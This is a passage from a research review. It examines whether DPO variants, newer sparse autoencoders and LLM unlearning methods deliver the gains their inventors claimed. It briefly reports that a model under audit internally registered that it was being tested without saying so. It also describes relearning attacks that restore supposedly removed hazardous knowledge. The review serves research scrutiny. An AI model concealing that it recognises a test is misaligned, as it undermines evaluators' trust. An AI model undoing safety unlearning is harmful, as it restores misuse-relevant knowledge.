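SimPO's result also shows the effect of skipping tuning. Li did not tune the variants individually, and ran SimPO with β at 0.1 and γ at 0.5. This made the ratio of γ to β 5, ten times the value recommended in the SimPO paper. At that ratio, a typical token of the preferred answer has to be almost 150 times as probable as one of the rejected answer to reach the margin. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned SimPO for mathematics on larger Qwen models, the best β was 20, the highest they tried. But unsuitable settings can't fully explain SimPO's result,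 because with the same settings it was the best method on the 7B model, at 85.8% compared with 83.9% for DPO. Li traced part of that lead to answers in the format that the scoring program expected.

Differences between methods also depended on the test. Models trained on GSM8K problems with five different methods differed by up to 19.3 points on GSM8K, but by only 0.5 points on MATH, a harder set of problems they had not trained on. Reporting only the GSM8K scores would have been very misleading about how much the choice of method matters.

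Saeidi and colleagues, in *Insights into Alignment* (2025), also evaluated DPO and several variants on a range of tasks, but their comparison was less thorough. Gorbatovski and colleagues point out that the study used a single value of β and one model size, and Li adds that it included no repeated training runs.

### Settings and data

Many papers could report a gain over DPO partly because its results depend heavily on its settings. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained the same models with many combinations of learning rate and β. On Qwen3-4B, the best combination was about 295 points ahead of the worst on the Elo rating scale, which means an 84.5% chance of winning a comparison. DPO's whole improvement over the SFT model was 176 points, and the worst settings made the model worse than it was before DPO.

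For comparison, ORPO's lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2, 28.3% to 26.8%, equals about 12 Elo points. The two studies used different models and judges, so the comparison is rough, and nobody would deliberately choose DPO's worst settings. But running DPO with settings from another paper could easily lower its score by 12 points. Mahadik and colleagues found that the best settings did not carry over reliably to another model size or set of preference pairs. *Direct Preference Optimization* had advertised good results with "virtually no tuning of hyperparameters", which may have encouraged later authors to leave their DPO baseline untuned.

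The best settings for a baseline depend on what it is being tuned for. On the 4B model, the best learning rate for chat benchmarks was a fifth of the best rate for tests with known answers. If Gorbatovski and colleagues had tuned their models for knowledge or truthfulness, the methods might have ranked differently.

The choice of data also seems to matter more than the choice of loss. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison et al., 2024) varied the parts of preference training one at a time. Better preference data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%. Replacing DPO with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm usually used in RLHF, improved mathematics by up to 2.5% and general performance by up to 1.2%. Moving from DPO to PPO is a larger change than swapping one direct alignment algorithm for another, yet its largest gain was smaller than the largest gain from better data.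 A student with limited time might well achieve more by improving the preference pairs, although the result would be harder to present as a new method.

### The case for the successors

Some evidence does favour the variants. RainbowPO combines useful parts of several of them and reports that the combination did better than the individual methods. If none of the changes had any effect, combining them should not have helped. Gorbatovski and colleagues also found at least one clear difference between two pairwise methods. On Mistral 7B, SimPO scored 22.3% on Arena-Hard and IPO 15.9%, with 95% intervals that did not overlap. But IPO scored higher on AlpacaEval 2, 24.5% to 23.1%, so the better method depended on the benchmark.

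Papers on newer variants continue to report gains. *ξ-DPO* (2026) describes a method that beat SimPO's best tuned results. It also beat another variant, AlphaDPO, by a relative 12% on one model, equivalent to raising a win rate from 30% to 33.6%, but did slightly worse than AlphaDPO on another model. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) tests an add-on called MaPPO, which adjusts the loss using estimates of how good the answers are. It improved DPO and four variants on three benchmarks, apart from small drops on MT-Bench. Adding one component to five methods is a better test than comparing one new method with DPO, because a badly tuned baseline is less likely to explain five gains than one. But nobody has yet tested either method in a comparison like that of Gorbatovski and colleagues.

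The best defence of the variants may be that some are easier to use. Gorbatovski and colleagues compared the methods at their best settings, which took hundreds of days of processor time to find. Most users can try only a few settings, so a method that works well at most of them would be valuable even if its best score were no higher than DPO's. *ξ-DPO* makes this argument, and reports that its results changed little when its main setting changed. Ahrabian and colleagues (2024) took the same view in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment*, which compared how well methods tolerate imperfect settings. They also proposed a variant of DPO that adjusts for length.

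Claims about convenience need checking too. SimPO saves memory because it has no reference model to run. But *SimPO* acknowledges in a footnote that DPO could be just as efficient if programmers ran the reference model before the main training, which was not standard practice.

### How long the controlled test took

Gorbatovski and colleagues posted *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* nine months after SimPO appeared and 21 months after DPO. APO-Zero, ASFT and Cal-DPO all came out during those nine months. Anyone choosing a method in that period had to rely mainly on comparisons by the methods' own inventors, who each used different models and settings. According to the paper's plain-language summary, these differing recipes made it unclear which design choices mattered. SimPO was two years old by ICML 2026.

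Cost explains part of the delay. At Li's assumed price of $3 per hour for each processor, 651 days of processor time costs about $47,000. Li's own study took 235 hours and cost about $705, but it tried only one setting for most methods. A new variant takes a one-line code change and a few training runs, while a fair test of eight methods takes hundreds of runs. We should expect new variants to appear faster than anyone can test them, even if reviewers had no preference for new methods.

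ICML's decision shows that a major conference will accept a comparison whose main finding is that popular methods barely differ. However, the paper went beyond re-testing existing methods. It also contains several theorems and modified versions of ORPO and ASFT, and its abstract reports how many points the modifications gained on AlpacaEval 2.

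## What does a method gain from having a name?

When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned β for ASFT, its AlpacaEval 2 score rose by far more than any successor's lead over DPO in their main results. They still listed the tuned version as ASFT, so a reader who sees only the scores can't tell that anyone improved it.

### A table row, a search term and a citation

A method with a name is easy to put in a table. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is about training models to write in a particular user's style. Before the main experiments, the paper compares DPO with four variants on two sets of Amazon reviews and reports the results in five rows labelled DPO, IPO, CPO, KTO and ORPO. No variant consistently beat DPO, so the paper uses DPO from then on. It still cites a paper for each of the four variants, so a method can gain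 a citation from a comparison even when it doesn't beat the baseline.

A name makes a method easier to find. A search for "SimPO" quickly finds the original paper and later comparisons, while a search for "average log-probability per token with a margin" is much less likely to find them.

Advice such as "tune the baseline's learning rate" has none of these advantages. An author who follows it changes a setting, and the only visible result is a higher score in the row labelled DPO. The author may cite the source of the advice, but no reviewer will complain that the table lacks a row for it.

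Reserving names for methods is mostly a matter of custom, since findings can have names too. Goodhart's law, for example, holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. Researchers can also name a way of choosing data. Jin and colleagues call their method GAP-DPO, although it uses the ordinary DPO loss and changes only which pairs of answers the model trains on. They also name two versions of the selection rule, UG and EG-UG, which have their own rows in the main results.

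### Why so many names end in "PO"

The ending "PO" is older than DPO. In PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), it stands for "policy optimization", where the policy is the model being trained. In DPO, it stands for "preference optimization", and most later authors kept that meaning. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* gives the losses of 11 methods, and all their names end in "PO" except KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, named after two psychologists). Its longer list of preference-tuning methods includes more than 20 names with that ending.

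Readers can tell from the convention roughly what kind of method to expect, but it leaves few short names. Only 26 names have a single letter in front of "PO". If seven groups each picked a letter at random, there would be a 59% chance that at least two picked the same one. Authors don't pick at random, and words such as "contrastive", "constrained" and "controllable" all start with "C".

### When two methods share a name

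| Abbreviation | Full name | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | Constrained Policy Optimization (2017) | Reinforcement learning under constraints |
| CPO | Contrastive Preference Optimization (2024) | Preference training without a reference model |
| CPO | Controllable Preference Optimization (2024) | Balancing several objectives |
| GPO | Group Preference Optimization (2023) | Predicting a group's preferences from a few examples |
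| GPO | Generalized Preference Optimization (2024) | A general form for losses such as DPO's |

These collisions cause mistakes. Jin and colleagues describe CPO as a recent variant of DPO, but they cite *Constrained Policy Optimization*, a 2017 paper by Achiam and colleagues that is six years older than DPO. Jin and colleagues almost certainly tested the contrastive method, which trains on preference pairs. They cite the paper that introduced it elsewhere, in their opening sentence, for a general remark about the success of language models. The error doesn't affect their scores, but it sends readers to the wrong method and gives the citation to the wrong people.

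Specialists who survey the field have the same trouble. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback* attributes CPO to the paper on controllable preference optimization in its list of methods, but its section on CPO describes the contrastive method. The list also has two entries called P3O, one from 2020 and one from 2023. Other names are nearly the same. R-DPO adds a length penalty, while rDPO is meant to cope with wrong labels. R-DPO also appears as LR-DPO in the section on the length penalty.

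The two GPOs appeared four months apart. *Group Preference Optimization* (2023) describes a way to adapt a model's answers to different groups of people without retraining the model, so it has little in common with the later GPO beyond the initials. A reader can usually tell which one an author means from the context or a correct reference. Nobody appears to have counted how often the reference is wrong, so these cases show only that such errors can happen.

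### One formula under several names

Different names can also hide how similar methods are. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, pointed out that training on preference pairs is a classification problem, in which the model has to tell the preferred answer from the rejected one. Statisticians had been collecting loss functions for such problems for decades. Let *z* be β × [*R*(A) − *R*(B)], the quantity inside DPO's loss. Choosing a loss function for *z* then gives a preference-training method:

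| Classification loss | Formula | Method with that loss |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + exp(−*z*)) | DPO |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − *z*) | SLiC |
| Squared | (*z* − 1)² | IPO |
| Exponential | exp(−*z*) | None |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − *z*)² | None |
| Savage | 1 / (1 + exp(*z*))² | None |

SLiC (Sequence Likelihood Calibration) originally had a term for imitating good answers, which this form leaves out. The squared loss matches IPO's once β is rescaled.

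Each of the last three rows could have become a paper with its own acronym. Tang and colleagues instead treated all six losses as one family. In a controlled experiment, the losses achieved similar trade-offs between performance and drift from the reference model, though the best β could differ a great deal. They also performed similarly at summarising text once β was tuned. Someone who introduced one of these losses separately and compared it with DPO at a β that happened to suit the new loss could easily have reported a gain.

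Several groups have since found it useful to bring the methods under a common analysis. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) treats DPO, IPO, SLiC and the GPO family as instances of one general loss, which allowed a single analysis to cover all of them. *AMaPO* (2025) analyses earlier methods by the margin each one demands between the two answers, then adds its own method, whose name also ends in "PO". *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback* lists GPO, a general form, as a separate method next to IPO, even though IPO is a special case of it.

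The names also make it harder to see which components the methods share. Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO), ORPO and SimPO all omit the reference model, and both ORPO and SimPO average log-probabilities over the length of the answer. A table with one row per name compares whole methods, so if SimPO beats CPO, the reader can't tell whether the gain comes from the averaging, the margin or the absence of CPO's SFT term.

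### What studies of acronyms and titles have measured

The best evidence on acronyms comes from medicine. *The growth of acronyms in the scientific literature* (Barnett and Doubleday, 2020) searched almost 25 million titles and 18 million abstracts from 1950 to 2019, counting a word as an acronym if at least half its characters were capitals. In titles, acronyms rose from 0.7 to 2.4 per 100 words, though the rate was fairly flat after about 2000. In abstracts, they rose from 0.4 per 100 words in 1956 to 4.1 in 2019.

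Most of these acronyms never came into common use. Of 1.1 million different ones, 30% appeared only once and 79% appeared fewer than ten times. Only 11% reappeared in another paper in the same journal within a year, and newer acronyms took longer to reappear than older ones. Medicine also has acronyms with more than one meaning, such as HR, which can mean heart rate or hazard ratio. Barnett and Doubleday note that acronyms are a recognised form of branding for clinical trials. Their role in preference training is similar.

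Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, applied the same counting method to machine learning. Acronyms in NeurIPS titles rose from 0.33 per 100 words in 1987 to 3.21 in 2024. In machine learning preprint titles, they rose from 1.60 in 2007 to 4.64 in 2025. The rate in other fields' preprint titles stayed between about 2.1 and 2.8, so the increase in machine learning isn't just a general trend in science.

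They also found that 88% to 89% of machine learning acronyms appeared fewer than ten times, compared with 79% in medicine. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the medical collection has about a thousand times as many papers as the NeurIPS one, which gives an acronym far more chances to reappear.

Acronyms are also only a rough stand-in for method names. The rule about capitals counts DPO and SimPO, but it also counts GPU and misses RainbowPO. The rise could partly reflect more use of other acronyms, such as LLM, and the study doesn't separate these from method names.

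Research on titles gives little indication of whether naming a method brings more citations. A paper about a new method typically has a title made up of the name, a colon and a description, but the evidence on colons is mixed. *Artificial intelligence technologies to support research assessment* (2022), a review, lists one study in which articles with a colon in the title had a median of 9 citations, compared with 12 for those without. In a study of economics articles, colons were associated with more citations.

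All these results are correlations, and the type of paper may explain them. *Text and Team* (2022), a paper on citations in software engineering, suggests that acronyms in medical titles may mark papers from large, influential trials, which would attract citations under any title. Similarly, researchers may be more likely to name a method when they think it is good or have released code for it.

No study seems to have isolated the effect of naming a machine learning method. A simple experiment could show researchers the same abstract with or without an acronym, then ask them a week later which methods they remember and would include as baselines. Without such evidence, the claim that names bring credit rests on reasoning about how tables and citations work, which is plausible but can't establish how large the effect is.

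### Names that suggest too much

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Lipton and Steinhardt objected to technical terms whose everyday meaning implies something that nobody has shown. Their examples include "thought vectors", the "consciousness prior", and techniques called "curiosity" and "fear". They argued that once such a term has a technical definition, later authors will confuse readers whether they adopt it or replace it.

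A name can also help a doubtful explanation spread. The inventors of batch normalization, a popular technique for training neural networks, said it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift". According to Lipton and Steinhardt, the inventors never defined this term precisely enough to test the explanation, and later work suggested it might be wrong. Other authors nevertheless repeated it as fact. "Covariate shift" was already a statistical term with a different meaning, but by 2018 a Google Scholar search for it listed the batch normalization paper first.

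Lipton and Steinhardt also described a case of misplaced credit much like the one with DPO's successors. Researchers had attributed a series of improvements in language models to new network designs. Melis and colleagues then found that better hyperparameter tuning explained the gains, and that with equal tuning, a design that had hardly changed since 1997 performed best. Lipton and Steinhardt suspected that authors emphasised complicated designs partly to satisfy reviewers who wanted technical novelty, and thought readers might have learned more from the details of the tuning. They acknowledged that they had made some of the same mistakes in their own papers, and that their article was not a balanced assessment of the field.

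Method names in preference training are more restrained, but some still contain a claim about the method. "Simple Preference Optimization" is simpler than DPO in that it has no reference model, but it has two main settings to tune, β and γ, where DPO has one.

Alignment researchers who post on forums instead of submitting to conferences face a similar complaint. One forum commenter argued that, without rigour and metrics, the incentives favour "inventing new cool terminology" and mathematics that impresses readers without leading to a useful claim. The commenter expected the forums to repeat many of the failures Lipton and Steinhardt described. But the commenter also thought that people who believe they are working on the world's most important problem might be less willing to distract others to advance their own careers.

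This is one person's impression, and nobody has counted new terms on the forums. The diagnosis also seems incomplete, because preference training has plenty of metrics and its researchers still coin new names rapidly. Metrics do matter once a name exists. People have a reason to drop a method that keeps losing comparisons, whereas a term for a vague idea can stay in use for years without failing any test.

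### The case for names

Names make methods easier to criticize. When Gorbatovski and colleagues reported that ASFT did worst of eight methods on AlpacaEval 2 with the larger Llama model, anyone who had considered using ASFT knew which method they meant. Without names, they would have had to identify each method by its formula or its authors, and readers would have found the result harder to look up. Jin and colleagues' table was useful for the same reason, despite the wrong citation.

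The same is true of terms for ideas. Ren and colleagues' "safetywashing" is a catchy term of the kind the forum commenter disliked, but it gave critics such as nostalgebraist something specific to discuss.

Even Barnett and Doubleday, who want scientists to use fewer acronyms, accept that acronyms can help with long technical phrases. "Direct Preference Optimization" is a reasonable candidate for one, since a paper on the subject may need to mention it a hundred times. The benefit is smaller for a variant that only its inventors will ever use, but they can't know when they name it whether others will use it.

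A descriptive label would often work just as well as a name. "DPO with a length penalty" fits in a table row and is easy enough to search for. Readers can also see from it which part changed, so they know what an ablation should remove.

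## Did later tests confirm the gains claimed for interpretability and unlearning methods?

Preference training could be a special case because its researchers relied so heavily on model judges, so this section looks at sparse autoencoders and unlearning. In both areas, researchers published many variants of a few ideas and compared them on scores that were easy to compute. Harder tests followed, mostly within a year. Newer sparse autoencoders kept their lead on the original scores but were seldom more useful than older ones. Most unlearning methods seem to hide knowledge instead of removing it.

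### How a sparse autoencoder works

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of numbers called an activation. The list has 2,304 entries in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model used in many of the tests. A single entry often responds to several unrelated concepts, so reading the entries one at a time reveals little. A common explanation, called superposition, is that the model has more concepts than entries, so it represents each concept as a direction (a pattern across many entries) and adds up the patterns of the few concepts present.

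A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo that addition. An encoder turns the activation *x* into a much longer list, *h*, and a decoder uses *h* to rebuild the activation:

*h* = ReLU(*E* × *x* + *a*)

*x̂* = *D* × *h* + *b*

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of *h* is a feature, and the matching column of *D* is the direction the feature stands for. Training adjusts *E*, *D*, *a* and *b* to minimise:

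loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of *h*)

The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second part penalizes activity, so most entries of *h* end up at zero. If training succeeds, a person can look at the texts that activate a feature and say what it represents. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) give the example of a feature that responds to mentions of the Byzantine Empire in English, French and Spanish.

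Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers can't check an SAE's features against the right answers. They instead compared SAEs on two proxy metrics, reconstruction error and L0 (the average number of active features per token). They often express reconstruction quality as the share of the model's predictive ability that remains when the reconstruction *x̂* replaces the original activation *x*. If the model's prediction loss is normally 2.5, rises to 10 when researchers set the activation to zero, and is 2.8 with the reconstruction, the SAE has recovered (10 − 2.8) / (10 − 2.5), or 96%.

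A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can score very well on both reconstruction and sparsity even when its features explain nothing. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an SAE with unlimited features could reconstruct perfectly with one active feature at a time, by having a separate feature for every possible activation.

### What the new versions changed

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) lists eight versions of the SAE that appeared in under 15 months. The first, from October 2023, used the loss above. The table shows five later versions.

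| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Gated | May 2024 | Decides whether a feature is active separately from how strong it is |
| TopK | June 2024 | Keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each token |
| JumpReLU | July 2024 | Learns a threshold for each feature and sets weaker activity to zero |
| BatchTopK | July 2024 | Shares the budget of active features across a batch of tokens |
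| Matryoshka | December 2024 | Nests small sets of features inside larger ones |

The original penalty makes the SAE underestimate the strength of active features, and the Gated version corrects this. For example, if only one feature is active, its true strength is 5 and λ is 0.4, the loss is (5 − *h*)² + 0.4*h*, which is lowest at *h* = 4.8. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) presented the solution as a "Pareto improvement", meaning a better trade-off between the two proxies.

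Matryoshka SAEs address a different flaw, called absorption. An SAE with separate features for "pig" and "mammal" should activate both whenever a text mentions a pig. But it can use one fewer active feature if the mammal feature comes to mean "any mammal except a pig", and anyone who relies on that feature will then miss the pigs. In a Matryoshka SAE, the smallest set of features has to reconstruct the activation on its own, so general features can't leave gaps for specific ones to fill.

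### Did better proxy scores bring better features?

For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types and scored them on eight metrics. With fewer than 100 active features, BatchTopK did best on the two proxies, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated and Matryoshka. But Matryoshka came first on five of the eight metrics across the usual range of active feature counts. These included absorption, how well single features matched known concepts, and whether researchers could change one fact in the model, such as which country Paris is in, without disturbing others. As the SAEs grew, most types got worse at separating concepts, but Matryoshka generally didn't.

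Some of the progress was real, since every later type beat the original on absorption and on three tests of how cleanly each type separated concepts. Among the later types, though, a better proxy score did not reliably predict better results on other measures. Kantamneni and colleagues found something similar when they classified text using features from eight versions. Newer versions did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

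Chanin (2026), who helped write the original SAEBench paper, audited six of its metrics in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* On two of them, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), scores fell during training when the test removed 500 features at a time, as if training made an SAE worse. Chanin advises against using either. Matryoshka had come first on five metrics, including these two, so the case for it now depends more on the other three.

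Chanin also trained four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in a single setting, using three random seeds for each. Only 7 of 34 metrics reliably distinguished the four. On several of the others, each seed produced a different winner, so the results from running the benchmark once would mostly be noise. Four of the seven reliable metrics measured reconstruction, which separates similar SAEs much more clearly than any existing measure of usefulness. This helps explain why researchers relied on it.

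The true directions in real activations are unknown, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on artificial activations generated from 3,200 known directions. In their more realistic setting, where some directions were far more common than others, four types of SAE each captured 71% of the variation in the activations. TopK found 43% of the true directions, but JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka found only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. But rankings on artificial data can depend heavily on the settings. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), cites another experiment in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when it kept 50 features instead of 20.

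Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on real activations while holding part of each network at or near its random starting values. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.69 compared with 0.72 for detecting concepts. In one version the directions could still move up to about 37 degrees from their starting point, so that version had learned something. But because the restrictions lowered the scores so little, a high score on these metrics can't establish that an SAE has found the model's own concepts.

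### SAEs against simpler methods

An imperfect SAE is still worth having if it does a useful job better than the alternatives. In early 2025, three groups tested whether SAEs meet this standard, and simpler methods did better in each test.

Kantamneni and colleagues studied probing, which means training a small classifier on a model's activations to detect some property of the text. They assembled 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines or spotting whether one statement follows from another. They expected SAE features to help most under difficult conditions, so they tested four: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. In most comparisons, they imagined a practitioner who tries several ordinary methods and picks whichever does best on validation data. Adding SAE probes to the practitioner's choices did not improve the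 final results on average under any of the four conditions.

One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99 when guessing would score 0.5. When the researchers translated the text into French, the score fell to 0.64 because the feature didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

The choice of baseline mattered as much as it did for DPO's successors. SAE probes that used only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. The figure rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use every token but the baselines still used only the last one, and fell to 8.7% once the baselines could use every token too. Kantamneni and Engels, who had wanted SAEs to win, wrote in the forum post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that promising results had repeatedly "tricked" them until they found a strong baseline.

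*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both detection and steering. Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, so that its answers bring in a chosen concept. The 500 concepts came from automatically written descriptions of SAE features, which might be expected to favour SAEs. For steering, a model judge marked each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, relevance to the prompt and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three marks, so a zero on any one meant zero overall.

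| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference-in-means is a very simple method that subtracts the average activation for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. For detection, most of its advantage over SAEs came from having labelled examples, because SAEs nearly caught up when Wu and colleagues used the same examples to choose the feature. Choosing features this way did not improve steering. They accepted that poor descriptions of the features contributed to the SAEs' weaker results.

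Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) took up that point in *Steering LLMs?*, which they call a partial rebuttal. When they used a supervised procedure to choose and label the features, SAEs came close to LoRA on AxBench. This is a large improvement on the original result, but LoRA itself performed well below prompting. The procedure also requires labelled examples, and part of the appeal of SAEs was that they needed none.

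AxBench, by Wu and colleagues, re-tests existing methods but also introduces a new one, ReFT-r1. The abstract describes ReFT-r1 as competitive on both of the benchmark's tasks, although it was well behind prompting at steering on the larger of the two models tested.

The third group worked at Google DeepMind and included inventors of the Gated and JumpReLU SAEs. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that were not in the training data. An ordinary linear probe scored an almost perfect 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Probes that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts, where the team had expected SAEs to have the advantage. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half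 the gap.

Smith and colleagues decided to give SAE research lower priority because of their own negative results and those of several other groups, though they stressed that they didn't consider SAEs useless. They also suggested that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, which would explain negative results even with a perfect SAE.

### The case for discovery

Peng and colleagues accept these results but think they apply only to tasks such as probing, steering and unlearning, which start from a concept the researcher has already chosen. SAEs can also suggest concepts that nobody had thought of. For example, a researcher who wants to know what makes people click on a headline can train an SAE on headlines and check which of its thousands of features predict clicks. A linear probe can't help at this stage because the researcher doesn't yet know what it should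 detect.

The DeepMind team's experience fits this argument. While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues noticed that a feature for question marks was unusually good at separating harmless prompts from harmful ones. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. They corrected the data before training the linear probes, so the probes benefited somewhat from the method they outperformed.

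Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs to find similar flaws in two of their datasets. In one, AI-written text tended to end with a full stop and human text with a space. They later found the same flaws with logistic regression, so SAEs weren't necessary. Kantamneni and Engels added that SAEs had made the work considerably easier, partly because a public website already described the features. That counts in favour of SAEs, though nobody in these studies measured how much time they saved.

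By 2026 there was also an alternative to SAEs for discovery. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. The training goal is still reconstruction, but AI agents that used the method also did better than baselines on a practical task, investigating a deliberately misaligned model. Anthropic also used the method when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model internally represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

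Other researchers question the premise behind SAEs. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition and that most neurons can be understood directly. If so, SAEs have little to untangle.

The two best-known industrial teams have moved away from trying to break models down completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's turn towards problems where the team can measure progress directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) attributes a similar change at Anthropic mainly to the immediate need to monitor and investigate current models. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that usefulness depends on the task and the comparison, and that a feature can be good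 for controlling a model even if the explanation of how it works is wrong. The debate in 2026 is therefore mostly about which tasks suit SAEs, and few people still expect them to make models transparent in general.

### What unlearning benchmarks measure

An unlearned model should behave as if it had never seen certain material. Retraining without the material would guarantee this but is too expensive for a large model, so researchers look for cheaper training methods that produce a similar result. Two benchmarks from early 2024 shaped this research.

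For TOFU, Maini and colleagues invented 200 authors and wrote 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers train a model on all 4,000 pairs and then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. They can also train a second model only on the remaining authors, which shows what perfect forgetting would look like. The unlearned model should match the second model on questions about the forgotten authors and still answer questions about the others.

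WMDP, by Nathaniel Li and colleagues, concerns knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computer systems. It has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. After unlearning, a model should score close to 25%, as if it were guessing, but do as well as before on a general knowledge test. Unlike TOFU, WMDP covers knowledge that models learned in pretraining, and there is no model without that knowledge to compare them with.

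The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses normal training to make the unwanted answers steadily less likely, but it ruins the model if it runs too long. Another approach trains the model to reply "I don't know". RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which was released with WMDP, disrupts the model's internal activity on hazardous text and is meant to preserve it on ordinary text.

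Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), from April 2024, adapts DPO. It treats the unwanted answer, B, as the rejected half of a preference pair and leaves out the preferred half:

NPO loss = −(2/β) × log σ(−β × *R*(B))

*R*(B) is the same log ratio as in DPO. It starts at zero, where NPO pushes the answer's probability down as hard as gradient ascent does. The strength of the push is 2σ(β × *R*(B)), so it fades as the answer becomes less likely. With β at 0.1, it falls to 24% of its original value once the log-probability has dropped by 20. This makes NPO much less likely than gradient ascent to ruin the model.

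SimNPO followed in October 2024 and changes NPO in the way SimPO changed DPO, with the average log-probability per token, *M*(B), in place of *R*(B):

SimNPO loss = −(2/β) × log σ(−β × *M*(B) − γ)

However, both losses depend only on how likely the model is to give particular answers. Training can reduce the losses by making those answers unlikely, even if the model still has the knowledge.

### Is the knowledge gone?

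In *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker and colleagues (2024) made small, harmless changes to the benchmarks. In TOFU, for example, they combined a question about forgotten material and one about retained material in one prompt. Some supposedly forgotten information reappeared. In other cases, the model had lost much more of the knowledge it was supposed to keep than the original benchmark showed. They also warned that the benchmarks leave it unclear what a model should forget, which makes it easy to design a method that fits the test questions and little else.

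Later work suggests why mixed questions cause problems. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), Dang and colleagues found that unlearning can teach a model to treat words from the forgotten material as a trigger, so its answers get worse when such a word appears in an innocent question. A benchmark that keeps the two kinds of question separate would not detect this.

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested the metrics used to evaluate unlearning. They combined the TOFU, WMDP and MUSE benchmarks in one framework with 16 evaluations, and released more than 450 trained models. To test a metric's faithfulness, they checked whether it could distinguish models that had learned the relevant facts from models that hadn't. They also checked whether its results held up after they trained the model further or stored its weights at lower precision. A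 metric that fails these tests can produce a clear ranking of methods without accurately measuring which facts the models retain.

Relearning tests give more direct evidence. Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained unlearned models on some of the facts they were meant to forget, then tested them on others that could not be inferred from the first set. If unlearning had removed the knowledge, this retraining should not have helped, but the models recovered 88% of their pre-unlearning accuracy. Deeb and Roger also found that unlearning may look more robust when tested on facts learned in recent fine-tuning than on facts learned in pretraining. TOFU tests facts learned in fine-tuning, so it may overstate robustness even when researchers include relearning.

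The newest papers treat this weakness as established. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) cites seven earlier studies in which models recovered knowledge after modest extra training, and takes this to suggest that unlearning suppresses knowledge. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) adds that people can undo unlearning by accident when they train a model for a harmless, unrelated task. NPO seems particularly fragile. According to the survey on cyber defence, Fan and colleagues found that after NPO, small changes to a model's weights can reverse the unlearning.

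Some methods do resist relearning better than others. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or "I don't know" training on TOFU quickly regained the forgotten material. The paper's own method, DareU, slowed this relearning but did not match retraining from scratch. These comparisons come from the method's inventors, so they need the same independent check as the earlier claims.

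Suppression is still useful if users can reach a model only through a company's website and can't retrain it. It is much less useful for models with downloadable weights, which anyone can train further. Like unlearning, several other safeguards against misuse have proved less robust under stronger testing than their developers first reported.

### Bad incentives or hard problems?

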